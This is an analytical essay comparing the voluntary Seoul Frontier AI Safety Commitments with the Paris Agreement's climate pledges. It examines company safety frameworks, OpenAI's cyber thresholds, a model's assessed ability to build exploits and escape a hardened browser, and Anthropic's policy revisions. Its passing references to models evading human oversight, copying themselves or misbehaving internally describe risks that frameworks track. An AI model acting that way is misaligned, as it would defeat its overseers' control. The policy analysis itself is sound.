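# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments compared with the Paris Agreement's national climate pledges

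## What the companies promised in Seoul and how the Paris Agreement works

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies to address severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish its own safety framework, explaining how it will measure and limit these risks.

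The Paris Agreement is the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015. Each state that joins it, called a party, writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Most NDCs set a target for cutting or limiting greenhouse gas emissions by a given year. The parties report on their progress and assess it together every five years.

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement pledge and review. Each member sets its own pledge, and the members then examine the pledges and whether they have been fulfilled. The Seoul commitments clearly include pledging, since each company sets its own risk limits, just as each state sets its own emissions target under the Paris Agreement. How much review they include is harder to tell and depends on the details of both texts.

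### What the signatories agreed to

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but took on no duties under them. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

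On 7 February 2025 the British government updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to note that more organisations had agreed to the commitments. The news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, eleven American and three Chinese. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model had just sent Nvidia's share price down, is not among them.

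The core idea was older than the summit. Several companies had begun to publish frameworks of their own accord in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the work of a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In Seoul a larger group promised to do the same, with a deadline: the next summit in the series, which France held in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. (METR later counted twelve companies with a published framework.)

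The text itself runs to fewer than a thousand words. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, has three "outcomes" with eight numbered commitments under them. Commitments I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. In short, the signatories undertake to:

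- I. Assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. Set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and watch how close a model comes to them.
- III. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, for example changes to a model's behaviour or protection of its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.
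- IV. Lay down in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.
- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take account of new standards and science.
- VI. Adhere to the first five commitments, with assigned roles and enough resources.
- VII. Tell the public how they are carrying out the rest, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as governments.
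- VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Commitments II to IV form a procedure. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and judges how much risk is left. It may continue only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

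A model that reaches a threshold can still go on sale if its safeguards are adequate. The company makes the judgment at each step, including whether the safeguards are adequate.

The signatories also accepted expectations about how they choose their thresholds. They should seek input from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, the government of the country where they are headquartered, and keep the thresholds in line with international agreements that government has joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached it. These expectations mostly use the word "should", while the eight commitments begin with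 "will".

The signatories also affirmed current best practices outside the numbered list. These include internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), work towards sharing information, security against hackers and disloyal insiders, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also include public reports on what a model can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of frontier AI on the world's greatest problems. None of these practices has a threshold or a stopping rule.

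The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, they do not apply to a signatory whose best model trails the leaders, and the threshold rises whenever the leaders release a better model. This limit may be sensible, since the worst new dangers are likely to appear first in the strongest models, but it leaves unclear what some of the twenty signatories agreed to do beyond publishing a document.

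The signatories describe their commitments as voluntary, and the text provides for no secretariat, inspector or penalty. A signatory may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Several supporters quoted by the British government treated the commitments as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, some of which has since arrived.

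An earlier agreement had already given a reason to doubt promises of this kind. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that four AI developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, according to Politico, three of the four had yet to do so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

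### Why climate negotiators gave up on negotiated targets

Governments tried binding emissions limits before they turned to climate pledges that each country sets for itself. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 set a general objective of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and a non-binding aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted legally binding limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. They negotiated these limits with one another, and a body with an "enforcement" branch oversaw compliance. Developing countries took on no new commitments.

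This design ran into trouble as soon as the parties had to renew it. According to *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note by a law professor for the United Nations (Bodansky, 2021), governments opened talks in 2005 on what should happen after 2012, and it soon became clear that few countries would accept a second round of Kyoto limits. The protocol also did nothing to restrain emissions in the developing world. Negotiators therefore sought an agreement that could cover more of the world's emissions, and more countries would join if they could choose what to offer.

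The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement based on pledge and review, without legal force. Some countries' pledges were so vague that others could not tell what they meant. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, notes that the negotiating community forcefully rejected pledge and review in 2009, then built a treaty on it six years later. She attributes the change partly to US domestic politics, which tightly limited what American negotiators could accept.

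Governments fixed some of Copenhagen's faults before the Paris conference. In Durban in 2011 they agreed to negotiate a new instrument that would apply to all parties, but they could not settle whether it would be a treaty, so they used deliberately ambiguous wording. In Warsaw in 2013 they replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions", which left open whether the pledges would be binding. In Lima in 2014 they agreed on what information a pledge had to contain, so that others could understand it. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 states had submitted a pledge. The conference adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015, and it came into force on 4 November 2016.

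Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris: Beyond the Climate Dead End through Pledge and Review?*, call the Kyoto regime unsuccessful and the Paris Agreement a decisive break from it. But they argue that negotiators achieved near-universal membership by accepting vague obligations and wide discretion for governments. They expected that many governments would be tempted to use that discretion to do less.

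### Pledge, report, stocktake, new pledge

The negotiators let each country choose its own pledge but set a common goal and a fixed routine for all of them. Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets the goal of keeping the rise in global average temperature "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Article 4 adds that global emissions should peak as soon as possible and that in the second half of this century humanity should remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. No article divides this effort among countries, so that is left to the parties.

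The routine repeats every five years:

1. Each party sends in an NDC, with enough information for others to understand it, and the secretariat records it in a public registry. The party must then pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it.
2. Under the enhanced transparency framework of Article 13, each party reports every two years on its emissions and on its progress towards the pledge. Technical experts review the report, and the other parties take part in a further discussion of it.
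3. In the global stocktake of Article 14, the parties assess their collective progress towards the agreement's goals. The first took place in 2023.
4. Each party writes its next NDC in the light of the stocktake. The treaty's authors expected each pledge to go further than the last, an expectation known as the ratchet.

A twelve-member committee looks after implementation and compliance in a manner that Article 15 describes as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Governments worked out much of the detail later, adopting most of the "Paris Rulebook" at Katowice, Poland, in 2018. The Rulebook's decision on transparency alone takes up 35 pages.

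The treaty legally requires each party to submit an NDC, account for it and report on it, but not to achieve it. Under Article 4, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" contributions that it "intends to achieve". Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, thought that legal form might signal stronger commitment and give more assurance of compliance, but that nobody could say definitively how much it mattered.

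Since no court can order a party to meet its target, the system depends on other kinds of pressure. Falkner (2016), writing soon after the conference, observed that governments tend to express lofty aspirations and avoid tough decisions. He argued that the pledge-and-review process and the later ratchet would make a difference only if they mobilised domestic and international pressure.

### Companies and states, and a missing common goal

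The Paris Agreement's pledges come from states, while the Seoul commitments were made by companies. A state that pledges to cut emissions has to change the behaviour of millions of drivers, farmers and power stations, and it can pass laws to do so. An AI company pledges only its own conduct and decides which models to train and release, so in one sense its promise should be easier to keep. But its rivals may not have made the same promise, and it answers to investors, whereas a government answers to voters or at least to other governments.

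They also differ in legal force. The Paris Agreement is a treaty that legally requires its parties to follow certain procedures, such as submitting an NDC, but not to meet their targets. The Seoul commitments are not legally binding on either outcomes or procedures, so a signatory that never publishes a framework breaks a promise but not international law.

The Paris Agreement has a temperature goal against which its pledges can be measured. Because greenhouse gases have a common unit, analysts can add up the NDCs, estimate the warming that would follow and compare it with 2 °C. In the decision that adopted the treaty, governments acknowledged that their first pledges fell short. The Seoul text has no equivalent goal, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe or a list of abilities that no model may have without safeguards. It also has no common unit of risk. One company may set its threshold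 far above another's, and both can still fully keep their promises.

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, summarised in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They agreed that an AI model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also stated an "ambition" to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds, for discussion before the AI Action Summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. The statement concerns governments' future work and adds nothing to what the companies promised.

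A single number might not suit AI risk. Warming depends on the sum of everyone's emissions, so one country's restraint can in principle offset another's excess. But one badly guarded AI model could lead to a catastrophe, however careful the other developers had been. A common goal for AI might therefore have to be a minimum standard for every developer, which is closer to what the ministers described than to a temperature limit.

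The table sets out the working parts of the two arrangements.

| Working part | Seoul commitments (2024) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Twenty AI companies | States and the European Union |
| The pledge | A safety framework with the company's own thresholds | An NDC with the party's own target |
| Common goal | None | Warming well below 2 °C, with efforts towards 1.5 °C |
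| Revision | Allowed, with reasons given in public | A new pledge every five years, which should go further |
| Reporting | Public transparency, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Emissions and progress reports every two years |
| Outside checks | Each company explains what part outsiders play, "if at all" | Expert review, then discussion among the parties |
| Stock-taking | No provision | Global stocktake every five years |
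| Legal standing | Voluntary text | Treaty with binding procedures and non-binding targets |
| Response to failure | No provision | Non-punitive committee |

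## How each side sets its own pledge

Governments choose their own climate targets, but they have agreed on a detailed list of what each pledge must explain so that others can understand it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted only a few general expectations of this kind. Their safety frameworks are therefore harder to check than a well-written climate pledge, and harder to compare with one another.

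### What goes into a climate pledge

In most NDCs, a government promises that by a target year it will cut its emissions by some percentage from their level in a base year. The percentage means little without knowing the base year and which sectors the target covers. A country that uses the year its emissions peaked as its base year will report a bigger cut than one that uses an ordinary year. A country can also make its target easier to meet by leaving out a sector whose emissions are growing.

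NDCs take different forms. Under Article 4, developed countries should set absolute targets for their whole economies, while developing countries should move towards such targets over time. In the meantime, some developing countries promise to keep emissions below a projected level or to emit less per unit of economic output. The least developed countries and small island states may submit strategies and plans instead.

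Many developing countries also divide their pledge into an unconditional part and a conditional part. A country might promise to cut emissions by 15% with its own resources, and by 30% if it receives foreign finance and technology. This division reflects the treaty, which entitles developing countries to support and recognises that more support will allow them to aim higher. But conditional pledges are harder to judge, because a country that received some support can argue that it needed more.

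Article 4.8 of the UNFCCC treaty text obliges every party to provide the information necessary for "clarity, transparency and understanding" of its NDC. Governments spelled out what that means at Katowice in 2018. The list is in the UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*, and has seven headings:

1. The reference point: the base year, emissions in that year, the target in numbers, the source of the data and the circumstances in which the party may update the figures.
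2. The time frame, and whether the target applies to one year or several.
3. The scope: which sectors and gases the pledge covers.
4. The planning process, including public participation and how the global stocktake informed the pledge.
5. The assumptions and methods behind the figures.
6. Why the party considers its pledge fair and ambitious, given its national circumstances.
7. How the pledge contributes to the goals of the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement.

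Parties must supply this information from their second NDC onwards, "as applicable" to their kind of pledge. Governments only encouraged it for first NDCs. The list has no heading for how a pledge divides into conditional and unconditional parts, so each country explains that in its own way.

A second annex sets the accounting rules. Parties must use methods assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. They must avoid counting the same reduction twice and keep their methods consistent between making the pledge and reporting on it. They should try to include every category of emissions and must explain any they leave out. Once a party includes a source, it must keep including it. Governments plan to start reviewing these rules in 2027 and to decide on any changes in 2028.

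### The UK's target for 2035

The British prime minister announced the UK's latest target at the UN climate conference in Baku on 12 November 2024. The details are in the UK government's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland’s 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution* (2025), which follows the Katowice list heading by heading.

The UK promises to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by at least 81% by 2035, compared with 1990. Net emissions are total emissions minus the gas that forests and soils absorb. The government estimates base-year emissions at 817.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and puts the limit for 2035 at 155.3 million tonnes. Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit that converts each greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect.

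The headline leaves out some details that the rest of the document supplies:

- The base year is 1990 for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, but 1995 for the fluorinated gases used in products such as refrigerators.
- The target covers energy (including transport), industry, agriculture, land use and waste. It also covers Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Gibraltar.
- It excludes the UK's share of international aviation and shipping. The government explains that its independent advisers recommended this, and that it reports those emissions separately. It will count them under a domestic emissions cap for 2033 to 2037.
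- Only emissions in 2035 itself count. The UK could emit more than planned from 2031 to 2034 and still meet its NDC, although the domestic caps, which apply to five-year totals, limit how far it could do so.

The government will judge whether it has succeeded by comparing net emissions in 2035 with the target, using the emissions inventory it submits to the UN in 2037. It re-estimates past emissions every year as data and methods improve, so the limit in tonnes will change while the percentage stays fixed. If statisticians raised the base-year estimate by 10 million tonnes, for example, the 2035 limit would rise by 1.9 million.

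The government chose the target on the advice of the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that Parliament created by law. The committee called the target a credible contribution to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. It also reports to Parliament on the government's progress.

An outsider can check most of this. Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom*, an assessment by independent analysts, converts the target into 153 million tonnes on the group's own accounting, slightly below the 169 million the group considers compatible with 1.5 °C. The analysts could do this without the British government's help because the document gave the coverage and the percentage.

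Fairness is harder to check. The Katowice rules require a party to explain why it considers its pledge fair, but they set no standard of fairness, and nobody has to agree with the explanation. An outsider also couldn't tell from the UK's document whether its policies would be enough, because the government promised a full plan "in due course". Pledges that consist of plans, or that depend largely on foreign money, give an outsider much less to check than the UK's does.

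### What goes into a safety framework

A national climate pledge usually commits a government to a result by a fixed date. A company's safety framework has no base year or target year, and its promises are conditional. If the company's models never reach a threshold, it can keep those promises by testing its models and publishing what it finds.

In December 2025 METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then and identified nine common elements. The table shows how many frameworks contain each one.

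| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
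| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

The gaps are mostly in the parts that would constrain a company. All twelve companies describe how they will update their frameworks, but Cohere has no conditions for halting deployment or development. Lacking a capability threshold doesn't by itself break the Seoul commitments, because signatories may base their thresholds on other things, such as estimated risk.

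The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which could make AI progress too fast to supervise. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, and Naver and xAI include loss of control over a model. Cohere concentrates on more familiar harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without listing them, so readers have no standard list for spotting omissions, as they do with the gases and sectors in the climate rules.

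Even companies that cover the same risk set different thresholds for it. Several have a threshold for helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon, but they define that person differently. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic described someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42's threshold concerns someone with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft has four risk levels, and the highest is for a model that greatly helps a low-skilled person make a known weapon or an expert make a highly dangerous new one. Help for someone with a scientific education falls one level lower. Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when a model's help is expected to cause additional harm on a "severe scale".

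### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyberattacks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, contains all nine elements that METR identified, and its cyber levels show how they fit together. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework, but the company was still using the same levels that November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

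OpenAI first decides which risks to track. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.
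- The harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

OpenAI's list covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. The company removed persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. Under the climate rules, a government that has included a source of emissions must keep counting it. Seoul signatories may drop an area as long as they explain the change.

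Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it substantially increases an existing danger, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger with no precedent. For cyberattacks, the definitions are as follows:

- High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might automate entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.
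- Critical: with the right tools but no human help, the model can develop working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

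OpenAI then tests for these abilities, starting with automated tests. Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of its abilities, since someone may later find a better way to use it. OpenAI can follow up with expert attempts to misuse the model or studies by outside organisations. It then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so no score is decisive.

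OpenAI's assessment of a model called Astra shows why a company's own risk thresholds leave room for judgment. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Three weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model had. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

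OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra could do the same across many well-protected systems. The definition requires "many" critical systems, but the evidence OpenAI described in detail concerned only a few. Another company could have applied the same definition to the same results and kept its model at High.

The safeguards depend on the level. At High, OpenAI requires strong security against theft and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cyber capabilities, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI had not finished specifying the safeguards for Critical in the 2025 framework, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some of Astra's training, then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.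 The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

The decision-makers all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and the same two bodies may be involved. Outside experts can contribute evidence, but OpenAI decides when a model needs independent testing, and promises it only "when available and feasible".

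OpenAI has written a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its two upper tiers for cyberattacks use almost the same words as High and Critical in the first. But it sets a far lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, so a reader has to know which document applies.

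The table compares the two pledges.

| | The UK's 2035 target | OpenAI's cyber levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | Cut net emissions by at least 81%, to about 155.3 million tonnes | Add safeguards at High; at Critical, halt development until it has specified adequate ones |
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | None; a description of what a model can do |
| Scope | Seven gases or groups of gases, five sectors; no international aviation or shipping | Models with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
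| Test | Emissions inventory submitted in 2037 | Automated tests, expert assessment and judgment |
| Who chooses | Government, on the advice of an independent statutory committee | Company leaders, on the advice of senior staff |
| What an outsider can check | The arithmetic, the exclusions and the emissions data | Whether OpenAI published its results and reasons, and how well a released model resists misuse |
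| What an outsider can't easily check | Whether the target is fair | Tests on the unrestricted model, models still in development, and whether the remaining risk is low enough |

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked area and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact these to protect safety or intellectual property. Outsiders can therefore see that it made a decision and roughly why, but they would find it much harder to show that the decision was wrong. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and outsiders cannot measure whether it has done so.

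### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria to examine how much their frameworks commit them to in writing. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting passages, reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that a company or critic could dispute individual judgments.

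They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups:

- Identifying risks, including ones that nobody has foreseen.
- Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it.
- Reducing risk with safeguards.
- Governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision.

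Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This helps answer the complaint that the standard is unrealistic, since at least one company had already put each of those practices in writing. But 54% is still well below what the researchers would expect from a high-risk industry.

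These scores measure what companies have written, and a company might test its models carefully despite a thin framework or ignore an excellent one. The researchers caution that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. They also grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The results do not rank the companies by how safe they are, and a difference of two or three points means little.

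The finding on risk tolerance is the most relevant to the comparison with climate pledges. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. For instance, a company might accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year that its models contribute to an incident killing more than a thousand people, and then derive its thresholds and safeguards from that figure. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

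OpenAI's framework, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. Without one, a company in effect decides how much risk is acceptable each time it judges its safeguards good enough, and outsiders can't tell whether its standard has slipped. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

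### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

One argument for letting companies choose is that the science is young. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is "nascent and evolving". The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach for much the same reason. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench supports this argument. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a certain score on that test, a model that had memorised the answers could have reached the threshold without being dangerous. A low score could also understate a model's abilities if the testers had not yet found the best way to use it. Human judgment can correct for both errors.

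Another reason to let companies set their own thresholds is that they know their models best. They can test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and can do so while it is still in training, which outsiders rarely can. But a good threshold also depends on knowing who might attack and what they currently lack, and governments often know more about that. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Knowing a model well also qualifies a company to measure its abilities, but gives it no special authority on how much danger the public should accept.

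Critics of self-set thresholds reply that a company can't break a threshold that is vague enough. If it promises to act when a model gives attackers "meaningful" help, and also decides what counts as meaningful, it can always conclude that the model hasn't reached that point. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The signatories themselves accepted in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (AGORA copy).

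The Astra case somewhat weakens the critics' argument. OpenAI's definition was loose, but the company still applied it to its own model, even though this caused some delay. So a vague threshold can influence a company that wants to follow it, but it does little to restrain one that doesn't, and outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds of company apart.

The UK's target suggests that much of this vagueness is avoidable. Britain chose the 81% figure itself, and other countries can still check whether it gets there. AI companies have no common unit like the tonne, so their thresholds can't be added together, but each company could state the probability of disaster it would accept. Those figures would involve a lot of guesswork, but they would at least let outsiders see when a company had relaxed its limit.

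The science being new is an even weaker excuse for gaps in governance, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long experience with executive risk officers and internal audit. Of the areas Stelling and colleagues assessed, governance had the largest difference between the best documented practices, which together scored 75%, and the median company, which scored 20%. Only Anthropic documented in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

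## Rules for revising a pledge, and how companies have revised theirs

Members of both arrangements are expected to revise their pledges. Under the Paris Agreement, each new national pledge (NDC) is meant to be more ambitious than the last, while Seoul signatories may strengthen or weaken their safety frameworks at any time, provided they publish their reasons. Leading AI companies have added safeguards, but they have also loosened earlier promises, including promises to stop development.

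### What the Paris Agreement asks of a new pledge

Three paragraphs of Article 4 govern revision:

- Article 4.9 sets the timetable. Each party "shall" communicate an NDC every five years, informed by the outcome of the global stocktake.
- Article 4.3 sets the direction. Each successive NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the party's current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in the light of its responsibilities, capabilities and national circumstances.
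- Article 4.11 covers changes between deadlines. A party may adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

At Glasgow in 2021, governments also encouraged one another to use the same target years, so that pledges made in 2025 would run to 2035 and those made in 2030 to 2040.

The treaty does not define progression. A higher percentage cut is the obvious sign, but a government can also claim progression because its new pledge covers more gases or sectors, or because it has moved from a target per unit of economic output to a limit on total emissions. Pledges with different target years are also harder to compare, since a bigger cut by a later date can mean slower annual progress. The UK's new pledge requires faster annual cuts than its previous one. The previous NDC promised a 68% cut between 1990 and 2030, an average of 1.7 percentage points a year, and the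 new one adds 13 points in five years, or 2.6 a year.

### Whether a government may lower its target

Lawyers disagree about how binding Article 4.3 is. Treaty drafters normally write "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation, but here the negotiators chose "will". Some lawyers read the word as a shared expectation, so a government that offered a weaker pledge would disappoint the other parties but not break the law. Others read it as a duty.

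The International Court of Justice came closer to the stricter view in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The court found that parties must prepare "successive and progressive" NDCs that together are capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Advisory opinions influence national courts and diplomats but do not bind states, and this one did not directly settle how a government may revise a pledge partway through the pledge's term.

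Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement permits a party to raise its pledge but does not mention lowering it. Some argue that lowering is lawful because permission to raise a pledge does not forbid lowering it. Others answer that the paragraph would be pointless if a party could adjust its pledge in either direction.

The dispute became practical in the spring of 2017, when Donald Trump's advisers were debating whether the United States could stay in the treaty and weaken the target it had inherited from the Obama administration. Some of them feared that Article 4.11 ruled this out. Susan Biniaz, who had been the State Department's leading climate lawyer during the negotiations, argued that the treaty encouraged countries to strengthen their targets but did not legally prohibit weakening them. Trump chose to withdraw, so nobody tested her interpretation.

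### The Seoul rule on revision

The Seoul signatories address revision in two sentences. In AGORA's copy, they cite the "evolving state of the science" and reserve the right to change their approaches to all eight commitments. When they do, they "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

A company that quietly edits its framework breaks this duty to explain, but the signatories accepted no other limit on revisions. They set no deadline for revising, no required direction of change and no standard for a company's reasons. A company does not have to give notice before a change takes effect, and no outside body has to accept its explanation.

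It is also unclear how much the signatories may change. In commitment IV they promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, with no exception for what rivals do. On a narrow reading, a company may change how it carries out this promise but may not drop it. On a broad reading, the eight paragraphs are themselves the "approaches" that companies may change, so a company could drop even this promise if it gave reasons. The wording supports either reading, and nobody has the authority to choose between them.

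Some of the revisions that followed had more to do with competition and politics than with the science.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes in each version and usually gives the reasons for them.

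Anthropic's central promise remained in place through the first three revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

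The company changed a good deal around that promise. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research. It also relaxed several rules:

- A model able to copy itself and survive on its own had previously triggered stricter safeguards. Now it would trigger only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen this threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities needed the stricter level.
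- The company had required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. It extended this to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams towards frequent testing at the expense of better testing.
- It dropped a fixed safety margin between the point at which tests raised an alarm and the threshold itself. The science of testing, it said, was not mature enough to justify a precise figure.

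Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, published in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it reasoned that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into distinct levels.

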